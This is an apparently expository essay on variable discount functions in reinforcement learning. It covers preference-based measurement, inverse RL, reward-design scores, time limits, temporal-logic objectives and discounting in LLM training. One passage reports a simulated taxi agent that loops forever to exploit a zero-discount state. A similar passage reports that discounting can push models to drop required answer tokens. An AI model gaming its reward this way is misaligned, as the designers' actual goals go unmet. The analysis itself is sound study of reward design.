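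A general value function adds up a quantity that later work calls a cumulant. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives as examples whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible. An agent can learn to predict cumulants alongside its main task, to get more information from each step or to provide extra inputs for its policy.

The discount helps determine what a value function predicts. Suppose a robot sees something red with probability 0.1 at each step, and the cumulant is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. With a constant discount of 0.9, the value is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is roughly the number of red things the robot can expect to see in the next ten steps. If the discount is instead 0.9 until the robot sees red and 0 at that moment, the value x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9x, so it is about 0.53. This is the probability of seeing red before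 a random deadline ten steps away on average. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) uses both kinds of prediction.

A discount that depends only on the state would be enough for these examples. White's discount can also depend on the transition between states, which some predictions need. For example, to predict whether a taxi in a grid will hit a wall, we can set the discount to 0 whenever the taxi tries to move but stays where it is. We can't detect the collision from the resulting state alone, because the taxi could have reached the same place without hitting anything.

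### Subtasks that keep the original reward

General value functions allow a very wide choice of options, many of little use for planning. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) propose learning options whose cumulant is the original reward and whose stopping value depends on the estimated value of the end state. They add a bonus for reaching a chosen feature, such as a doorway. Without the bonus, the agent would more or less solve its main task again and probably gain nothing from the option.

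One test of the idea uses a grid of two rooms connected by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field lies between the start and the hallway, and each step in it gives a reward of −1. The discount is 0.99 per step. The best route goes around the field and is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

The part of this route that leads to the hallway takes 12 steps. As a single transition, it has reward 0 and discount 0.99¹², or about 0.886. The hallway is then worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and multiplying the two gives 0.843 again. A shortcut through the field would increase the discount by only about 1% for each step it saved, while each step in the field would lower the return by close to 1.

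If an agent learns an option for the shortest path to the hallway, the option goes through the field despite these penalties. Planning with this option was slower than planning with single actions alone, possibly because the planner had to check five choices in each state instead of four and the fifth was rarely useful. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than either.

The size of the bonus matters too. With a bonus weight of 1, the option went around the field. With a weight of 100, the bonus for reaching the hallway so far outweighed the penalty that the option took the shortest path through the field. A weight of 10 gave a route in between, and planning with it was still efficient. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

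The agent can learn an option's reward and discount with the same kind of update as any other value. Both are general value functions. The reward's cumulant is the original reward, and its stopping value is 0. The discount has cumulant 0 and stopping value γ, which gives 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729 for the three-step option. The update that Sutton and colleagues print uses a stopping value of 1 for the discount, which would give 0.81 because it omits one factor of γ that their definition of the model includes.

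## Can the discount function be measured from preferences?

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a discount function exists for those preferences, and Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for calculating it. The person repeatedly judges which of two lotteries is better, and the algorithm uses these judgments to calculate a reward and a discount for every transition.

### From break-even points to discounts

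The algorithm takes the empty history ε, each transition t, and each transition followed by itself, t·t, and sorts these histories from worst to best. For each one, it then finds the break-even lottery between the worst and best of them, as we did for the trip to Bangkok. This puts all the utilities on one scale, which the algorithm shifts so that u(ε) = 0.

The reward of a transition is r(t) = u(t). By the recursion, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t) = (1 + γ(t))u(t), and therefore

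γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

Suppose the only transition is a week of holiday, and a person prefers two weeks to one and one to none. They are indifferent between one week for certain and a lottery with a 62.5% chance of two weeks and a 37.5% chance of none. If no holiday is worth 0 and two weeks are worth 1, then one week is worth 0.625, which is the reward. The second week adds 0.375, so the discount is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6.

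The printed search for the break-even point contains an error. When a history is better than the current lottery, the search raises the weight on the worst outcome, which makes the lottery even worse. Ordinary bisection, which halves the remaining interval each time, works. Swapping the two directions would not be enough, because each step would still change the weight by half its current value, and these steps don't necessarily shrink near the answer.

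Sorting n histories takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and the search at a fixed precision takes a number proportional to n. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are 40 transitions and 81 histories. Sorting the histories takes at most about 440 comparisons, and locating the 79 break-even points to within 0.001 takes ten each, or 790 more. A computer that can look up the preferences can do this quickly, but few people would carefully answer 1,200 questions about lotteries. The precision may also be too low. If t is worth only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 in u(t·t) changes the discount by 0.1.

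### Transitions with utility zero

The formula is undefined when u(t) = 0, because it then divides zero by zero. For example, a year in which the bakery breaks even has utility 0, and so do two such years in a row, whatever the discount. The formula also requires a transition that can immediately follow itself. In the cliff example, stepping down from the high path doesn't qualify, because it can't be repeated without climbing back up.

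The ratio that we used earlier to isolate the multiplier avoids both problems, as long as the futures L and M have different utilities:

γ(t) = (u(t·L) − u(t·M)) / (u(L) − u(M)).

The original formula is the case L = t and M = ε. For the break-even year, with expanding and carrying on as the two futures, the ratio is (10 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1.

When any transition can follow any other, the repair doesn't lengthen the list. We choose the transition b whose utility is farthest from zero and replace each t·t on the list with t·b. The discount is then (u(t·b) − u(t))/u(b), and dividing by a number larger in magnitude also reduces the effect of errors. If even b has utility zero, every history does, and the discounts make no difference.

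A second pair of futures tests the axioms, because both pairs must give the same discount factor. In Pitis's example of work and play, one pair gives a day of play a discount factor of 1.1 and another gives it −0.1, so no discount function fits those preferences.

### What an agent's own choices reveal

The algorithm uses preferences over hypothetical histories. An agent acting in an environment reveals less because, as Pitis notes, it only chooses between prospects that start in the same state. As the two-room example showed, we can rescale utilities separately for each starting state without changing any of these choices, even those among lotteries.

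Let the new utility of a future from state s be c(s) times the old one plus b(s), with c(s) > 0. For a transition t from s to s′, substituting into the recursion gives

new discount: m′(t) = m(t) c(s)/c(s′)

new reward: r′(t) = c(s)r(t) + b(s) − m′(t)b(s′).

The added constants b affect only the rewards. Practitioners use this freedom in potential-based reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The multipliers c affect both the rewards and the discounts. If an action can lead to several states, its new discount can depend on which one the agent reaches, even if the old discount did not.

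On the cliff, suppose we double all utilities from the high path and leave the others alone:

| Transition | Old reward and discount | New reward and discount |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 25 and 0.5 | 50 and 0.5 |
| High to middle | −2 and 0.9 | −4 and 1.8 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 and 0.875 | 0 and 0.875 |

Stepping down twice from the high path is now worth −4 + 1.8 × 80 = 140 instead of 70, and staying on the high path forever is worth 100 instead of 50. The agent makes the same choices as before, although one of its discounts has risen from 0.9 to 1.8.

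The discount for staying high doesn't change because c(s) and c(s′) are the same number. More generally, if the agent goes from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, the product of the three discounts is multiplied by

c(1)/c(2) × c(2)/c(3) × c(3)/c(1) = 1.

Choices among lotteries therefore determine the product of the discounts around a cycle, but not the individual discounts. They also determine the ratio of the discount products along two routes with the same start and end. Because selling half and a break-even year both lead to the same decision about expanding, the bakery owner's choices show that selling half has half the discount of a break-even year. If every state can be reached from every other, such choices determine nothing about the discounts beyond the cycle products, and any two discount functions with the same cycle products differ only by a rescaling.

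For a transition that ends where it began, one question is enough to find the discount. Let R be the plan to repeat t forever. Since u(R) = r(t) + m(t)u(R), we can rewrite the recursion as

u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + (1 − m(t))u(R).

If m(t) is at most 1, it is the probability of following L now, rather than never, that makes the gamble as good as waiting one step before following L. On the high path, waiting one step before descending is as good as a 50% chance of descending at once and a 50% chance of staying forever. On the middle path, the chance of descending at once has to be 87.5%. Each comparison concerns a single state, so these probabilities don't depend on how we compare the two paths.

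Under a constant discount γ, the discounts along any cycle of n transitions multiply to γⁿ, and rescaling can't change that product. The discounts of 0.5 and 0.875 on the cliff both belong to cycles of length one, so a constant discount would require them to be equal. Even an observer who only sees choices made from one state at a time can therefore rule out a constant discount there.

### Estimating discounts from observed behavior

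Most data contain actions rather than choices among lotteries. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences from such data. Both fields often assume a Boltzmann policy, under which the ratio of two actions' probabilities in a state determines the difference between their values. If the inverse temperature β is 1, we can fit the behavior perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. The value of every state is then the logarithm of the sum of its action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. The future therefore adds nothing to any action's value, so these rewards fit the behavior under every discount function, whether constant or not.

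In the data, each transition is followed by only one future, the agent's own later behavior, so to estimate a discount we need something that changes the future without changing the present reward. Economists call the assumption that a variable does this an exclusion restriction, and *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes its use in several applied models.

Suppose many shop owners decide each month whether to stay open or close for good, where closing is worth 0. Two groups earn the same this month, but a new road will bring customers to the first group from next month on. Next month, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second will close. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, being in business next month is worth −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00 to the first group and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the second, a difference of 1.39. If the odds of staying open this month are 3.5 times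 as high in the first group, staying open is worth log 3.5 ≈ 1.25 more to them. Since both groups earn the same this month, this difference comes entirely from the future, and the discount factor is 1.25/1.39 ≈ 0.9.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. For the shops, the equation has a single solution because closing ends the decision problem. In general, it can have several solutions, but only finitely many. The model in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) has two unknown discount factors, so identifying them requires at least two restrictions. By the same reasoning, identifying separate discount factors for 40 transitions would require at least 40 restrictions.

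The shop example appears to give the discount for a single step, which choices within each state can't determine. The extra information comes from assuming that choices are equally noisy in every state. Doubling the utilities in one state and halving β there would leave the choice probabilities the same but change the estimated discount.

Another approach is to compare several people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that experts share one reward function but each have their own constant discount. In three small simulated tasks with three experts each, they tried every combination of discounts in steps of 0.01. Only the true discounts allowed a reward that reproduced all three experts' policies. With only two experts in one of the tasks, every pair of discounts fitted, each with its own reward. About 40% of those rewards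 did poorly on new tasks, so a wrong discount can do harm even when it fits the data.

These results used the experts' exact action probabilities. Yao and colleagues have another algorithm for experts who always choose the best action. In the same task, it estimated discounts of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which are in the right order but don't match the true values. Neither method extends easily to discounts that vary by transition. The policies supply one equation for each expert, state and action, and a separate discount for each such combination would already add as many unknowns as equations.

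### Time steps and long-run visits

Even a correctly measured discount is hard to interpret because it depends on the length of a time step. A discount of 0.9 per minute is about 0.998 per second and 0.002 per hour. If discounts vary, the discount for several steps merged into one is the product of the discounts along the path taken, so no single conversion applies to the whole function.

Small errors in the discount also matter a great deal when it is close to one. Pitis points out that raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving a constant reward forever by more than 10% (from 100 to about 111 for a reward of 1). In Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, the same change would lower the break-even chance of t·t rather than nothing only from 50.251% to 50.226%, and nobody could reliably tell these two lotteries apart.

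Pitis suggests asking about long-run accumulations of the discounts instead. For a given policy, let G again be the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by discounts. The generalized successor representation is

S = I + G + G² + … = (I − G)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Its entry for s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, with each visit weighted by the discounts before it. Multiplying S by the rewards gives the utilities. For the walker who may stumble, the weighted visits from the high path are 2.5 to the high path, 1.5 to the middle and 13.5 to the low path. With rewards of 25, −10 and 10, the total is 62.5 − 15 + 135 = 182.5, as before.

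A 1% error in every entry of S changes each part of this total by 1%, whereas a similar error in a discount near one can change the total by a large factor. Pitis also cites evidence that people store predictions covering many steps. The entries are invariant to the time scale, as he claims, only if we measure visits by their duration rather than in steps, because halving the time step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent spends in a place.

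Asking about S doesn't remove the need for a common utility scale. Multiplying the utilities from each starting state s by a factor c(s) multiplies the entry for s and s′ by c(s)/c(s′), so doubling the utilities from the high path changes the three numbers to 2.5, 3 and 27. Only the entry for returning to the starting state stays the same. Pitis doesn't test the proposal on people.

### Scoring a reward and a discount together

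It is easier to check a proposed reward and discount against someone's preferences than to derive them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score such a pair by comparing its ranking of trajectories, or of lotteries over them, with a person's ranking. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, their trajectory alignment coefficient is

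(P − Q)/(P + Q).

The measure of agreement is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement, and the full formula also adjusts for ties. In the paper's example, a successful drive has return 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The other five pairs agree, so the measure is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

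The definition uses a constant γ, but the score depends only on returns, so we can also compute it for a discount function. For the six walks from the high path compared earlier, the optimizing MDP at γ = 0.9 reverses one of fifteen pairs and scores 13/15, or about 0.87. The varying discounts score 1, but a perfect score on a finite list doesn't prove that the discounts are right, particularly if the list contains no lotteries.

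Potential-based shaping adds a term that depends on the starting state, like b(s) above. This term cancels, leaving the coefficient unchanged, only if the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another, where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two reward functions at a time. Each participant worked under all three conditions:

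| Information shown with the rewards | Choices of the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The "better" reward was the one that trained agents to perform better. Participants believed the ranking came from a domain expert, but the researchers had generated it from the same performance measure they used to judge the choices. The study therefore shows that the score helps people match a known objective. It gives no evidence about whether real experts rank trajectories consistently, and participants compared rewards rather than discounts.

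In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had people design rewards instead of choosing between them. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using preferences that one of the researchers had given by hand. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

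The researchers avoided this work by replacing the count of matching pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so that a program can adjust the rewards to increase the score. They learned only rewards this way, but returns also depend on the discounts, so the same method could in principle adjust a discount for each transition.

The number of comparisons needed may limit any such method. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient, with preferences from a vision-language model, to predict which of two reward functions would train the preferred racing agent. The predictions were comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, even though the task was to choose between complete reward functions and did not involve estimating discounts.

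## What changes for someone who specifies a task?

A designer who lets the discount vary has to specify both a reward and a discount for each transition, and can get either one wrong. If the bakery owner overstates the reward for selling half by 1, every plan that starts with the sale looks better by 1. If she instead overstates the discount by 0.1, the sale looks better by 1 when expansion follows, but by only 0.4 when she carries on as before. A wrong discount is harder to spot because its effect depends on everything that comes later.

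### The taxi experiment

White demonstrates this with a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, which has to collect a passenger at one platform and take them to another. Each step has reward −1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, which has reward 0. A right turn costs an extra 0.05, a left turn 0.1 and reversing 0.2, and these costs double with a passenger on board. The discount is 0.99 everywhere except at the pickup, where White compares a soft termination of 0.1 with a hard termination of 0. The taxi learned a different route for each:

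| | Discount 0.1 at pickup | Discount 0 at pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Turns before pickup | left, right (cost 0.15) | left (cost 0.1) |
| Turns after pickup | right, right (cost 0.2) | left, left (cost 0.4) |
| Total reward reported | −7.7 | −8 |

With a discount of 0, nothing after the pickup counts, so the taxi skips a turn on the way to the passenger and arrives facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip. But it makes the extra turn before the pickup if the discount is 0.1.

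The printed costs don't fully explain these results. They make the routes differ by 0.15, while the reported totals differ by 0.3. Doubling all the turn costs gives both totals exactly if one of the eight moves is free. An exact planner also wouldn't choose the better route at a discount of 0.1. That route costs 0.05 more before the pickup and saves 0.2 afterwards, but the discount reduces the saving to about 0.02. The discount at pickup would have to be above roughly 0.25, and doubling the turn costs doesn't change this threshold. White's explanation of why a hard termination loses information still holds, but the discount in a soft termination can also be too small to make the planner choose the better route.

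In a third version, White gives a discount of 0 to the state in which the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board. After collecting the passenger, the taxi drives one cell away and comes back, because entering that state again removes all later penalties from the return. Coming back has a return of −2.6, which is better than driving to the destination, so the taxi repeats this loop forever.

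White also tested a range of constant discounts, counting completed pickups and drop-offs and adding up the turn costs over 100 steps, with 5,000 runs. With several of them, the taxi never got close enough to a platform to pick up or drop off anyone. White says a constant discount should in theory lead to the same route as the soft termination, and she attributes the failures to numerical imprecision. Almost every step costs 1, so small differences in turn costs are hard to detect in a long discounted sum.

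She judges all the policies by completed trips and turn costs, without discounting either. The discount factor of 0.1 at pickup is therefore a way to split the problem into two parts that are easier to solve, not a measure of how much anyone cares about the passenger's journey.

### Why a bonus on every step is not neutral

Adding the same number b to every utility changes no preference. To see what this does to the rewards, add b to both sides of the recursion:

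u(t·τ) + b = [r(t) + b(1 − γ(t))] + γ(t)(u(τ) + b).

Adding b to every utility leaves preferences unchanged and adds b(1 − γ(t)) to the reward for each transition t. If the discount is constant and the task never ends, this amount is the same at every step, so a uniform bonus doesn't change preferences. At γ = 0.9, for example, a bonus of 1 per step adds 10 to every utility. If discounts vary, the amount that preserves preferences varies too. It is zero for a transition with discount 1 and b for a transition that ends the task.

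Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel, which has reward 5 and ends the task, or wait, which has reward 0 and discount 0.9. The designer wants to encourage the robot and adds 1 to every reward:

| Plan | Original value | With 1 added to each reward | With 10(1 − γ(t)) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Wait once, then deliver | 4.5 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

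The uniform bonus makes waiting forever the best plan, because delivering the parcel stops the bonuses. Any bonus above about 0.56 has this effect. The neutral version gives a bonus of 1 for waiting and 10 for delivering, which replaces all the bonuses the robot would otherwise have collected. A designer who models the end as an absorbing state gets the same result by giving the bonus there forever, since 5 + 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.

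Adding the same penalty to every step can also change the best plan in a task that never ends. On the cliff, stepping down twice from the high path and then staying low is worth 70, while staying high forever is worth 50. An extra penalty of 3 per step lowers these values to 40 and 44. Staying high is now better because the discount of 0.5 there gives most future penalties little weight.

### Discounts that describe a goal and discounts that help learning

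The discount is usually part of the goal if the designer also applies it when evaluating the finished agent. If the designer evaluates the agent without it, the discount is usually a tuning parameter, and the designer should be willing to drop it when a better algorithm or more data makes it unnecessary.

A designer might tune the discount because the agent knows little about its environment. White cites a 2015 paper by Nan Jiang and colleagues, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, on the benefits of learning with a smaller constant discount. When an agent plans with a model estimated from few observations, looking far ahead can fit the plan to errors in the model. A shorter horizon can therefore produce a better policy, even when judged over the longer horizon the designer cares about.

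An algorithm can also set the discount, as *AdaGamma* does. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, van Hasselt and Silver adjusted it by gradient descent while an agent learned to play Atari games. Such a discount is there to aid optimization, and it changes during training because the value that works best for the algorithm changes.

### Time limits

Software often interrupts a run after a fixed number of steps so the agent can start again somewhere else. Giving this interruption a discount of 0 wrongly treats it as the end of the task.

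Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with a discount of 0.99, so continuing is worth 100. The program restarts the agent every 100 steps and marks each restart with a discount of 0. If the agent keeps a single value estimate and doesn't observe how many steps have passed since the last restart, its average discount is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and it learns a value of about 50. It would then accept a reward of 60 to stop for good, even though continuing is worth 100.

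The usual remedy, described in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018), is to keep the ordinary discount at the interruption and apply it to the estimated value of the state the run had reached. Changing the discount alone would not be enough in White's format, because the next state after a restart is the starting state, and the program would wrongly use that state's value.

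If a task has a real deadline, such as a delivery that is worthless after noon, a discount of 0 at noon is correct. The agent's state must also include the time, because the best action at 11:59 differs from the best action at 9:00.

Limits on episode length also affect comparisons between algorithms. White points out that a short limit can penalize an algorithm that takes longer to reach the goal in its first few episodes but then learns faster. She suggests limiting the total number of steps instead and running as many episodes as fit.

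### Temporal-logic objectives

Some designers already specify tasks with two discount factors. They write the requirements as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that can express, for example, "keep returning to the charger and never enter the danger zone". A program translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress, and adds the automaton's state to the environment's state. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

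Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into rewards and discounts. An accepting state has reward 1 − γ_B and discount γ_B, and every other state has reward 0 and a discount γ that is closer to 1. Their experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. If γ were exactly 1, the time between visits wouldn't matter, and infinitely many visits would be worth

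0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 + … = 1.

Three visits would be worth only about 0.03. The expected return is therefore close to the probability of satisfying the formula, and converges to that probability as both discounts approach 1, provided γ approaches 1 faster. Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that once γ is above some threshold, a policy that maximizes the expected return maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

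Comparing two plans shows why one discount isn't enough. The first starts in an accepting state and is certain to visit one every 100 steps. The second has a 50% chance of starting in an accepting state and visiting one every 10 steps, and otherwise fails at once. Each visit has reward 0.01.

| | Certain, every 100 steps | 50% chance, every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
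| Constant discount 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.052 |

The formula ranks the certain plan above the gamble. A constant discount reverses this ranking because it rewards frequent visits. Moving the discount closer to 1 doesn't help, since the return then measures how often visits happen.

In one of the 2019 experiments, a robot on a grid sometimes slips sideways and has to reach a safe region without entering an unsafe cell. On the shortest route, it has a 20% chance of entering one. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that almost surely avoids the unsafe cells.

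Several later papers set γ to 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a state that isn't accepting, and the agent stays forever in whichever it enters. The accepting state satisfies V = 0.01 + 0.99V, so its value is 1. The other satisfies only V = V, which any number solves. If the agent's estimate for that state happens to be 2, it prefers the action that never satisfies the formula, and no update corrects the estimate. The equation has a unique solution if γ is below 1, or if we set the value to zero in every set of states that can trap the agent and contains no accepting state. With γ = 0.99999, the wrong estimate shrinks, but it takes about 69,000 updates to fall from 2 to 1.

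Here the formula describes what the designer wants, and the two discounts translate it into a form that a learning algorithm can use. Someone who only cares whether the robot satisfies the formula has no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.999. But the discounts can also count as part of the specification. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats the automaton and both discounts together as the objective, so a policy that is best under those discounts is correct by definition, even if another policy is more likely to satisfy the formula.

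*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) puts discounting into the logic itself, because ordinary LTL is very sensitive to small changes in probabilities. Suppose a robot must stay safe forever and has probability p of failing at each step. It succeeds with probability 1 if p = 0 and probability 0 if p is one in a billion, and no finite amount of experience can reliably distinguish the two cases. With discounting, very late failures hardly count, so the two cases have nearly the same value. Discounting makes learning easier by changing the goal, so the designer has to decide whether the new goal is acceptable.

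More recent work keeps the varying discount. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) combines it with simulators that let an agent calculate how small changes in its actions would affect its return. The method reached up to twice the return of methods with ordinary all-or-nothing rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under an assumption common in this literature, the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. It describes guarantees for learning with continuous states and actions as an open problem.

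### Short answers from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it typically receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that developers commonly set γ = 1 so that discounting doesn't penalize long responses more than short ones. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 500 tokens would be worth less than 0.01.

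Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, do want shorter responses, because every token costs time and computing power. Their return is

γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for correct formatting),

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. For the correctness reward, a reasoning token has discount γ, while the tokens of the final answer and the formatting have discount 1.

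They prove that for γ close enough to 1, and a finite set of policies, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest average successful response. The meaning of "close enough" depends on the problem. Consider three policies that always use the same number of reasoning tokens:

| Accuracy and length | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
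|---|---|---|
| 90%, 400 tokens | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| 90%, 300 tokens | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| 80%, 100 tokens | 0.792 | 0.724 |

Under the larger discount factor, the best policy is the shorter of the two accurate ones. When γ is below about 0.9994, as with the smaller discount factor, a less accurate but even shorter policy is best.

Ayoub and colleagues therefore search for the smallest γ that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training problems. They compared the resulting models with models trained without discounting on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade school) and the harder MATH:

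| Model and test | Accuracy without and with discounting | Mean tokens without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% and 91.1% | 218 and 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% and 81.1% | 125 and 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% and 64.6% | 491 and 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% and 24.8% | 328 and 258 |

With the larger model Phi-4, discounting shortened responses to OLYMPIAD, a set of competition problems, from 1,060 to 708 tokens, but accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. Phi-4's accuracy rose on the other three sets.

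This discount reflects a preference, since the researchers want short answers and measure length in their evaluation. But we can't infer from the exact value of γ how much accuracy they would give up for shorter answers, because they chose it to avoid giving up any.

The choice of which tokens to discount also mattered. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers in the answer. The task requires these tokens, but a uniform discount gave the model an incentive to use fewer of them.

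Discounting and a small penalty per token, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as equivalent, both put accuracy first when they are very slight. Otherwise they can differ, because discounting doesn't penalize a wrong answer for its length. Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens to attempt, with a 5% chance of success. With γ = 0.9999, the attempt is worth about 0.045, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the attempt is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model does better to give up at once.

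### Separate discounts for turns and tokens

Language models also work as agents, taking turns with an environment such as a shopping website. Each turn can contain hundreds of tokens, so developers must decide whether a step is a token or a turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each complete response as one action, so a discount applies once per turn, however long the response is.

*VAGEN* (2025) uses two discounts, one between turns and one between the tokens of a single response. The algorithm first estimates each turn's advantage, meaning how much better the turn was than the policy's average. It then assigns this estimate to the last token of the response and passes it back to the earlier tokens. The discounts help the optimizer determine which turns and tokens deserve credit for a success.

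*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates advantages at both the turn and token levels. It uses a discount of 0.95 per turn and 1 per token on all four of its benchmarks. The token-level estimate also uses a discount of 1 between turns. A success ten turns away is therefore worth about 0.6 in the turn-level estimate and 1 in the token-level estimate, so the two estimates measure different objectives.

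A single discount function could avoid this disagreement by assigning a discount of 1 after every token in a response except the last, and 0.95 after the last. A whole response would then have a discount of 0.95 at either level, by the rule for joining transitions. Chen and colleagues have little reason to require the two levels to agree, because they want useful training signals and evaluate their agents mainly by success rate (95.5% on the household tasks of the ALFWorld benchmark), which is the same whether an agent takes five turns or twenty to succeed.

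They also assign a value of zero to whatever follows the last recorded step. If a run stops at a turn limit, this treats the limit as a real ending, which is appropriate if the benchmark counts the run as a failure.

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep γ = 1 at both the turn level and the token level. They prove that every interaction then has the same return at both levels, provided that the rewards and stopping rules match. They treat any limit on turns or tokens as part of the task and include the remaining budget in the state. To spread credit over turns, they vary λ, the trace parameter from temporal-difference learning, instead of γ. In one search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in estimated value within a run, so they let the influence of later outcomes decay once per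 turn rather than once per token.

Changing λ is safer than changing γ for this purpose. If the value estimates are exact, every λ gives the correct advantage on average, so λ affects only the error and noise in the estimate. A smaller γ makes a late success worth less even when the value estimates are exact. A designer who has no preference about delay can therefore tune λ and leave γ at 1.
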